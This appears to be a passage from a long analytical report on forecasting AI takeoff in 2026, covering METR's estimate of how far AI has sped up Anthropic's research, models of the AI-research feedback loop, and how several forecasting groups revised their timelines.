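The index may also exaggerate the acceleration because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader and less well-specified work. The index could also err in the other direction, since METR notes that it has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. For example, growth in mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI systems are now solving Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions.

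Revenue is a broader measure, since customers also pay for work that can't be graded automatically, but it is hard to interpret. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this increase in the growth rate came from a change in the mix of companies. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company had accelerated.

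### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which 80,000 Hours describes as two years of progress in one year. Before reaching that threshold, the company plans to make its AI much harder to steal and start monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Anthropic's public statements about the pace of progress changed substantially during 2026.

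| 2026 | Where Anthropic said it | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview system card | "well short of" a sustained doubling |
| August | Risk report | faster "by less than a factor of 2" |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times as fast |
| Before November | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times as fast |
| November | Filing for its share sale | threshold crossed |

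METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning after the first of these statements but before the others. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the staff survey that Anthropic cited weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it. In November, METR reported acceleration of this kind, with people still in charge of the research.

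METR used Anthropic's private numbers to check the August statement and estimated that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.97, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is slightly below 2, but the interval is too wide to determine whether the pace had doubled.

The statements also depend on what the current pace is compared with. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison between research with and without AI assistance, whereas METR's figure of about two compares this year's progress with earlier years'. On METR's central estimates, the two comparisons give different answers. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI. AI would then be making its progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is less than a doubling.

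Cotra concluded from the policy and METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic then said the same in its filing, but based that judgement partly on what it expects from its next models, for which outsiders have no scores. It said it was evaluating the implications.

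## Combining the measurements into a takeoff forecast

METR found that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but this describes the present, while people still run the research. A takeoff forecast has to cover what happens afterwards, so it needs a model that combines research uplift, the returns to software research (*r*) and the shortage of chips. Davidson and Houlden start from the day AI takes over all of a company's software research and ask how far software advances within a year. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research already sustains itself in 2026.

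### From full automation to years of progress

Davidson and Houlden measure AI progress by effective compute, which has recently grown about tenfold a year. They attribute half of that growth to more chips and half to better software, so software alone improved about 3.2-fold a year, or doubled about every seven months. In their scenario, the stock of chips stays fixed and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. The result depends mainly on three inputs.

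| Input | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room left for software to improve | 6 to 16 factors of ten | about 10 |

They estimated the initial speed-up from surveys of AI researchers, a list of specific gains that automated researchers could make, and a Cobb-Douglas formula. For *r*, they started from the historical estimates, then adjusted them for the fixed supply of experimental compute and for automated researchers becoming smarter as software improves. Their estimate of how much room is left for improvement is largely guesswork, and they call this a massive remaining uncertainty.

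Full automation, as they define it, raises research labour 900-fold. At the middle values, this gives an eightfold speed-up, which implies an exponent on labour of about 0.3. Software then doubles every 27 days at first. Because *r* starts at 1.2, each early doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. But *r* falls as software approaches its limit, and after about six doublings it drops below 1 and progress starts to slow. Software still doubles about 14 times in the first year. Three years of overall progress at the old rate is a thousandfold rise in effective compute, or ten doublings, so 14 doublings equal a little over four years of progress.

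Davidson and Houlden repeat this calculation many times with values drawn at random from the three ranges, giving equal weight to equal ratios. Software makes more than three years of progress in one year in about 60% of the runs, and more than ten years of progress in about 20%. It makes more than three years of progress in four months in about 40% of the runs, and more than ten in about 10%. For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. Making thirty years of progress in one year would require either 30 orders of magnitude of remaining room for improvement or a radically new kind of AI.

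### Which guess matters most

The next table shows the years of progress made in the first year when one input is set to either end of its range and the others stay at their middle values, with the exponent on labour at 0.3.

| Input changed | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| *r* | 1.6 | 10 |
| Room left to improve | 3.7 | 4.5 |

The initial speed-up and *r* cause most of the spread, and the initial speed-up alone nearly explains the 60% figure. Three years of overall progress is six years of software progress, so fitting it into one year requires software to improve at an average of six times its old pace. If *r* stayed at 1 and there were no limit, this would happen whenever the initial speed-up was above 6, which has a 60% chance under Davidson and Houlden's distribution. With the other inputs at their middle values, the three-year result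 holds for any *r* above about 0.85, so it doesn't require an accelerating loop.

The room left for software to improve mainly affects the chance of ten years of progress in one year. If *r* is 3.6, software reaches its limit within the year, so progress is six years at the low end of the range for remaining room and sixteen at the high end. Ten years of progress needs at least ten factors of ten of room, which has a chance of about 48% under Davidson and Houlden's distribution. They say it also needs *r* to stay high until software is close to the limit, and they consider the combination plausible but unlikely.

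The headline probability depends mostly on a quantity that nobody can observe until AI has automated the research, and much of the evidence for it came from surveys. The dispute about chips also affects this input more than any other. The model uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, which sets no ceiling on speed. A formula with a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights would cap speed at 5.7 times today's, so a year would bring at most 2.9 years of overall progress, and the 60% probability would fall to zero.

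Another problem with the fastest runs is that software doubles about every two days at its peak when *r* is 3.6, but training a large model takes weeks or months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to complete the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching such a date. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to build and gains twice as much as the previous one. The gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, but with only two generations a year, the total stays finite at every date.

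Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which companies use part of their software progress to shorten training runs, and another in which AI's help builds up gradually before full automation. In both versions, they still reached their main conclusion that progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast and might be more than ten times as fast. They don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

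### The loop as it stood in 2026

For an acceleration to sustain itself, the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency must multiply to more than 1. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate this condition with the return to research set at 1. For the response of capability, they use the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index against training compute across models. The slope is 6.5, so tenfold more compute goes with about 15 more points.

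The remaining factor is how much one more index point increases research effort. The other two factors are 1 and 6.5, so the product of all three exceeds 1 if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. A company would also gain roughly one point by making its algorithms 15% more efficient, so with a return of 1, research effort has to rise as fast as efficiency does. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so by this standard Anthropic's loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

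They had almost no direct evidence of how much each point adds to engineers' speed, so they worked backwards. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. A gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, is about fourfold. With that gain, the product is 0.56, well below 1.

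Several of these figures could easily be wrong. The table changes one at a time.

| What changes | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 |
| Uplift is 2 instead of 4 | 0.28 |
| Labour supplies one third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year | 0.64 |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 1.18 |
| Uplift is 12 instead of 4 | 1.01 |
| All the uplift came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |

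Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and labour is only part of what research needs. Both corrections weaken the loop. It would be weaker still if algorithmic gains depend on ever larger training runs, because 6.5 would then overstate what better algorithms achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

The last change in the table is the most likely to reverse the conclusion. An average over 16 points hides any increase in the response within that range, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been increasing. They cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by Claude and by human researchers, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. If the fourfold gain occurred within the last nine points, the loop had already reached the threshold.

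Anthropic's informal polls are weak evidence, but they allow a crude check on recent gains. The uplift that staff reported doubled to about 12 between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model. If research effort really doubled, the loop passes the threshold only if the internal model is less than 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, and outsiders don't know how far ahead it is.

The calibration also leaves out revenue. Their fuller condition adds the loops in which revenue from better models buys more chips. Suppose compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and companies' compute spending grows in step with their budgets. Budget growth of 4% per index point would then be enough to raise the total from 0.56 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year, which is about 7% per point if the index rises 15 points a year.

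This does not prove that the wider loop has passed the threshold. Some of the revenue came from customers catching up with existing models, and investors rather than customers pay for much of the research. If the total had been well above 1 since 2024, the best public score should have kept accelerating, but it has risen almost steadily. Still, a software loop that is too weak to pass the threshold by itself could be part of a larger loop that does.

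### Five to ten times too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues to argue that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". On the calibration above, 1.8 times stronger would be enough.

Different ways of estimating the response of research effort can account for a gap of this size. If running AI takes 10% of the research budget, Cunningham and colleagues' budget method gives a response of 1.5% to 3% per index point instead of 9%. The strength of the loop is then between 0.1 and 0.2, which is 5 to 10 times too weak to reach the threshold. Under this method's estimates, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI to reach it.

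That share is probably changing too fast for any one figure to stay accurate for long. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July, so it must have started at 1% or less. The budget method therefore supports Naam's claim about 2025 but is much weaker evidence about late 2026.

Naam's other evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's argument that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration. The same post reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably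 getting harder to find.

The task data are good evidence that agents cannot yet run research alone, as they would have to in Davidson and Houlden's scenario. They are weaker evidence about how strong the current feedback loop is, because an agent that fails at half of its four-hour tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time on the other half. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly in this way. The argument that there was no acceleration was fair in September, but METR's report is the main evidence against it.

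The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead thinks that AI research rewards persistence, as mathematics does. In mathematics, AI systems went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. If he is right, the response of research effort could rise suddenly, and a calibration based on the past would not predict the rise. The analogy is weakest for experiments, because a proof needs only reasoning and checking, while a new training method has to be run on chips.

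In October, Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* extended his argument to swarms of agents. He found that running many agents in parallel gets through a large number of problems faster but doesn't let them solve much harder ones, and that the gains may stop altogether. This matters for Davidson and Houlden, whose 900-fold increase in labour includes a 30-fold increase in the number of agents. Their exponent of 0.3 already allows for steep diminishing returns, since doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only 23%. If the hardest problems set the pace and adding agents stops helping with them, the exponent should be lower still. If progress comes from many small experiments, Naam's finding about speed supports their estimate.

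Naam says he could be wrong, as forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that the field needs better data.

### A doubled pace from a loop below the threshold

A loop that cannot sustain itself can still make progress much faster. Suppose the strength of the loop is 0.5. A 1% gain from outside, through new chips or staff, leads to a further 0.5%, then another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If outside inputs keep growing at their old rate, AI progress eventually settles at twice its old pace. In general, a loop of strength *s* below 1 multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *s*).

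| Strength of the loop | Long-run pace, compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | never settles |

METR's finding is therefore compatible with a loop below the threshold. METR's central estimates are that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. On those estimates, Anthropic moves about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI, which corresponds to a strength of 0.4. If AI's share is the same, the ends of METR's interval for the pace, 1.5 and 2.8, correspond to strengths of about 0.27 and 0.51.

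This is harder to reconcile with Naam's figures, which imply that AI speeds up progress by a quarter at most. But if Toby Ord is right that the true acceleration is only 1.4-fold, and AI again supplied 80% of it, the strength is 0.23, which is about four times too weak and close to Naam's range. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which implies a similar strength. The disagreement between Naam and METR over the loop thus depends largely on whether Anthropic's scores include a one-off jump from a larger model.

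The conversion assumes that the pace has settled. A loop just past the threshold would also go through a doubled pace on its way up, so the conversion could underestimate the loop's strength. It could also overestimate it, either because moving a large share of research compute to AI agents for the first time gives a burst that a company can't repeat, or because the agents quickly use up the easy improvements. In both cases, the loop's lasting strength would be below 0.4.

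A faster rate of progress differs from a self-sustaining one in how much it still depends on outside inputs. At a strength of 0.5, halving the growth of chips and staff eventually halves the pace of progress, and if they stop growing, progress gradually fades. Past the threshold, progress keeps speeding up even if those inputs stop growing. Outside inputs are not guaranteed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

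Critics of METR's report have pointed to this dependence. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, relays the objection that Anthropic's gains seem to come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster. METR ruled out only training compute as an explanation. If the compute used for experiments or for running AI researchers grew faster, outside inputs would account for more of the doubling and the loop for less.

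### Which observations would tell them apart

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 index points a year and then gain 19, which matches METR's ratio. The figures below are invented, and each row has the same first year but different later years.

| Explanation | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump from a larger model | 10 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| A higher pace that stays put | 10 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
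| A loop that strengthens but stays below the threshold | 10 | 19 | 25 | 33 |
| A loop past the threshold | 10 | 19 | 36 | 68 |

A second year of scores would distinguish a single jump from a loop past the threshold. It would not reliably distinguish a steady higher pace from a strengthening loop, because the difference between 19 and 25 is too small to detect with an estimate as uncertain as METR's. According to Infobae, METR warned that it might be underestimating the improvement if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further, as in the third row.

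Three or four years of scores would leave the last two rows hard to separate. If the loop strengthens from 0.47 to 0.6 and then 0.7, the pace rises every year, even though it would settle if the strength stopped growing at any of those values. Interpreting the scores also requires data on the growth of each outside input (training compute, experimental compute and staff). If the pace keeps rising while growth in these inputs slows, the loop is very probably past the threshold, but if the pace falls soon after the slowdown, the loop is not past it. A chip shortage at one company but not at its rivals would be a useful natural experiment.

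A company could also track how research effort responds from one model to the next. If it measured uplift the same way for each new model and divided the gain by the rise in index points, it could see whether the result was approaching the threshold of 15% per point. That threshold would have to be updated whenever estimates of the return to research changed. At a return of 2, it is only about 8% per point.

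The remaining series is the time between one generation of models and the next, which limits how fast the loop can run. The Indian Express reports that training of Anthropic's three unreleased models ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Those dates are about a month or two apart, but they do not show that each model helped build the next. If Anthropic trained the models in parallel, one cycle of the loop took longer than the time between those dates.

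## Whether new data have brought forecasters closer together

If measurement narrows disagreement, forecasters who see the same new data should end up closer together. 2026 is a test of this because several groups published dated forecasts before and after the main results. Most of these forecasts are about when a takeoff starts. Forecasting how long it lasts requires dating two milestones and taking the difference.

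### A year and a half sooner, still two years apart

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which automated AI research leads to a surge in AI capabilities. The group's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, usually expects faster progress than his co-author Eli Lifland. Both forecast when an automated coder will arrive, meaning when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

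In December 2025 the group published a new forecasting model that put the median date for full coding automation three to five years later than the April forecast had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes this shift mainly to better modelling of how AI automates research, and less to new evidence.

By April 2026 the dates had moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's new task suite and added newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

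That last change was a judgement, since no measurement shows what horizon is enough. Assuming steady exponential growth gives a rough estimate of its effect. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and with a doubling every 5.5 months it would take 68 months to reach three working years. A 4-month doubling time cuts this to 49 months, and also lowering the requirement cuts it to 43. The judgement therefore accounts for about a quarter of the total reduction. The group's own model gives earlier dates because it allows growth to speed up. The requirement matters less in such a model because the last doublings are the quickest.

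The update lists no similar change for Lifland, whose median moved about as far. But the trend is faster partly because METR switched to new tasks.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed on what the new horizon data implied, and each moved his forecast for the start of takeoff about a year and a half earlier. The gap between their forecasts shrank only slightly, from a little over two years to about two. Their medians for TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI), their term for an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the length of their forecast takeoffs hardly changed.

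Forecasts can also change without any new data. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* on the forum LessWrong, another forecaster claimed to hold a view between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked again and decided it was closer to Lifland's. The commenter attributed the change mostly to more careful thought, and added that these views were not very stable on reflection.

### Three methods that agree

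In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. It had become unhappy with relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and because people strongly disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards.

Its preferred new method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which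 has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the inputs were the forecasters' own guesses. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. The starting value, present uplift, is also very uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on METR's second trial. With that value and his other two guesses, the date moves to spring 2030.

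Uplift has a clearer endpoint than the time horizon but is harder to measure. The group still gave it the most weight of the three methods.

The group's forecasts of takeoff length still depended heavily on judgement. The August model assumes that a company must train a new system before it benefits from software improvements, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland then shortened his own takeoff forecast to allow for AI automating chip research, chip production and the wider economy, which the model leaves out. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster in the group, capped three quarters of his simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years for a similar reason. He also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum length of six months, in case real research has delays that the model misses. These adjustments are reasonable, but measurements of present systems do not determine their size.

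### The panels that expect AGI around 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a broader group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests). In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both forecasts are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

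The dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which makes them earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. The panel's median probability for that condition was 80%. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, so the unconditional median is later than 2050.

The panel's demanding definition of AGI can't explain much of the gap between its forecasts and those of the AI Futures Project. The panel's AGI has to outdo nine professionals in ten, while the project's TED-AI has to match the top experts. The panel's definition is stricter in one respect, because it covers "every occupation" while TED-AI covers "virtually all" tasks. That matters if one or two occupations prove very hard. The AI Futures Project also made clear in August that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The panel's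 forecasts include the effects of regulation or a pause, but these would have to delay AGI by decades to account for the whole gap.

Some of the panel's other results are hard to interpret. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises a question in which the institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of three scenarios for 2030. Someone who gives the fastest scenario a 30% chance might answer 30%, which is the average over possible outcomes, or close to 0%, which is the most likely result. Readers cannot tell which a panellist meant.

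*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) describes the fourth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which the institute designed to test beliefs about whether AI-driven improvements would set off an explosion of capabilities. The institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

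People who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and writes that by the next month she considered those for software engineering much too conservative. The AI Futures Project's doubling time of 5.5 months was also too long.

A panellist can admit such a mistake and still expect AGI around 2050. Under the institute's definition, AGI doesn't arrive until AI can do every occupation, and rapid progress in coding is weak evidence of how long that will take. Forecasters whose models turn coding ability directly into a date have to revise that date when a coding forecast fails, which is why Kokotajlo and Lifland revised theirs so often.

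A smaller survey shows why evidence may not bring forecasters closer together even when they agree on what it means. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

Suppose both groups then see a result they consider five times as likely if such an acceleration is coming as it would be otherwise. The experts' 20% becomes 56% and the superforecasters' 8% becomes 30%. Both groups have updated correctly, but the gap between them has more than doubled. Their forecasts would come close together only after several such results, or one that was nearly decisive. METR's November estimate of a twofold acceleration is evidence of this kind, but it covers one company and falls short of threefold.

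In September 2026 more than 20 researchers published a joint paper on the pace of AI. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to Exame's "Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study" (September 2026), they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Their agreement is notable because they came from universities and rival companies. But they agreed about where the trend leads if it continues, so someone who doubts that it will continue could also have signed.

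### Who moved after METR's report

METR's November estimates imply that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's, had put the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November below 4%.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now focused on a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The table includes dates for both this milestone and the automated coder, and only dates for the same milestone can be compared.

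| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group now expect the superhuman researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028, so they think the takeoff from one to the other could take less than a year. They named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

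The forecasters got different dates from different methods. Extrapolating research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation gave late 2027, and extrapolating workers' own estimates of their uplift gave mid-2028. The earliest median, February 2027, came from running their August model and keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the date later, because the futures that met both conditions typically had slower growth than the rest.

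The last method treats the speed-up of 1.7 as known, although METR would not have been surprised if the overall acceleration were only 1.3-fold. Suppose there was a 4% chance beforehand that the true speed-up was at least 1.7, and that an investigation like METR's would report such a figure 80% of the time if it was true and 10% if it wasn't. METR's report would then raise that chance to 25%. The 10% is invented, and someone who trusts METR more would use a lower number.

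A result this surprising is also a reason to doubt the model behind the forecast. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion. The AI Futures Project had earlier said that a year of data from 2026 should on average reduce its uncertainty, but could easily increase it, particularly if progress looked slow, because the remaining probability would then spread over more years. Progress looked fast, and the forecasts became more confident, even though the latest result had been nearly outside their range.

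The group also compares events with its AI 2027 scenario. In April it judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and in August at 70% to 90%, with research uplift lagging furthest behind. In November it calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change probably reflects how hard it is to measure uplift.

Other forecasters changed their estimates less, or had different ones to begin with. Zvi Mowshowitz made only minor changes, because he thought the companies' statements had already pointed to a large acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

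Paul Christiano, who proposed the world-output test of takeoff in 2018, says he now expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He was speaking for himself, not for the OpenAI Foundation, on whose board he sits.

### What kept the camps apart

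The AI Futures Project's forecasters converged in 2026, but the gap between them and the sceptics did not shrink. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its dates in April and May, so they can't show how its members reacted to METR's report. Ramez Naam, who responded to the evidence published in November, became more critical of the AI Futures Project's forecasts. He argues that the gap between such forecasts and real-world data is growing every month.

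The AI Futures Project's latest revision rests mainly on Anthropic's data, while Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google. Naam says he uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released data as detailed and high-quality as OpenAI's. Mother Jones reports that later in November OpenAI published its own research, which found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a metric similar to METR's main one. Both findings could be correct if the companies have progressed at different rates, and then neither side has a strong reason to accept the other's forecast for the whole industry.

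Comparable data from every company would remove this obstacle, but the two sides would still disagree about what progress on checkable tasks implies for the rest of research. The August update from the AI Futures Project cites early results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Halstead counted this as a reason to expect automation sooner. Naam thinks such tests use clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work, so the result gives him little reason to change his mind. METR's staff found none of the AI's proposals for evaluation design useful, which gives his view some support.

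Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to choosing research questions matters more than the exact doubling time of any trend. If it does, the forecasts for 2027 follow from extending present trends a short way. If it doesn't, AI could keep improving on every benchmark the forecasters use while people still decide what to investigate, and a forecaster who expected that would have no reason to change their forecast.

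The two camps could test the assumption by forecasting how well AI will do on work that people judge by hand, such as what share of AI-designed evaluations METR's staff would use a year from now. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should predict that most will be useful by then, and Naam should predict that few will.

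## Questions that data on present systems do not answer

People can measure the share of AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff would use, but most other disagreements about takeoff would remain, for one of three reasons.

Whether AI progress is "accelerating" is partly a question of definition, because the word means little until someone chooses a scale for measuring progress. Two people with the same data can therefore disagree about it without either making a mistake.

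Other cruxes concern conditions that nobody has observed. No company has had 900 times the research labour it has now, and nobody knows how close today's software is to the limit of what a chip can do.

The remaining key quantities can be measured now, but nobody has published the measurements. Cunningham and colleagues most want data on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the leading companies, how these companies divide their research budgets between people, data, experiments and running AI, and how much AI contributes directly, such as its share of technical advances.

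Most real disputes mix these, and part of each could become a measurement.

### The choice of scale

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it doubled about every seven months, close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR needed a unit like human time because models mastered each benchmark too quickly for anyone to draw one long trend line through the scores. METR therefore assumed that a task that takes a person an hour is harder than one that takes a minute. This assumption ranks tasks by difficulty but doesn't establish how much harder the longer one is.

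Suppose a 12-hour time horizon doubles every four months, reaching 24, 48 and then 96 hours within a year. It is equally correct to say that progress is accelerating fast, because the horizon grows by 12, 24 and then 48 hours, or that progress is steady, because the doubling time is constant.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether METR's time horizons were growing faster than exponentially. It fitted eight candidate curves to the logarithm of the horizons. A test for acceleration in hours would have shown little, because exponential growth always bends upwards on that scale. One of the eight curves was an exponential on the logarithmic scale, which in hours is an exponential of an exponential.

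Forecasters in the comments on *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* debated a stronger claim, that the horizon trend is "inherently superexponential". The argument is that if AI will match people at tasks of every length by some date, its horizon must reach infinity by then, and an ordinary exponential never does. One participant thought AGI would be hard to reach within a few years if the trend lacked this property and the horizon still took seven months to double.

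The deduction is valid, but a horizon can become infinite without any change in the pace of progress. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per hour of a fatal mistake that a person would have avoided, and this chance falls by one percentage point every month. The 50% horizon starts at 6.6 hours. It is 13.5 hours after five months, 69 hours after nine, and infinite after ten, even though the error rate fell steadily throughout. Sceptics can also reject the premise that AI will match people on tasks of every length by some date, and data on present models can't prove it.

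The best reply to the scale problem is that the strength of the feedback loop does not depend on how anyone scores capability. For example, the threshold of about 15% more research effort per index point also means that research effort must roughly double each time the horizon doubles, and the answer is the same in either unit.

This reply works for algorithmic efficiency, which has a natural unit in the compute that it saves. It works less well for capability. Cunningham and colleagues show that the condition for capability to accelerate needs another term, which measures how the response of capability to efficiency changes as efficiency grows. They put this term near zero because index scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. But they define capability as the exponential of the index. If they had used the index itself, the term would be slightly negative, since each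 gain would be a smaller percentage of a larger score. So whether capability is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it, even though the loop's strength does not.

Tracking the compute needed to reproduce one fixed ability, year after year, avoids the problem of choosing a scale for ability. If that compute halves in eight months, then in six, then in four, algorithmic efficiency is accelerating on any scale. Outsiders can't build this series for recent models because good figures for training compute are not available after 2024.

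### Extrapolating far beyond the data

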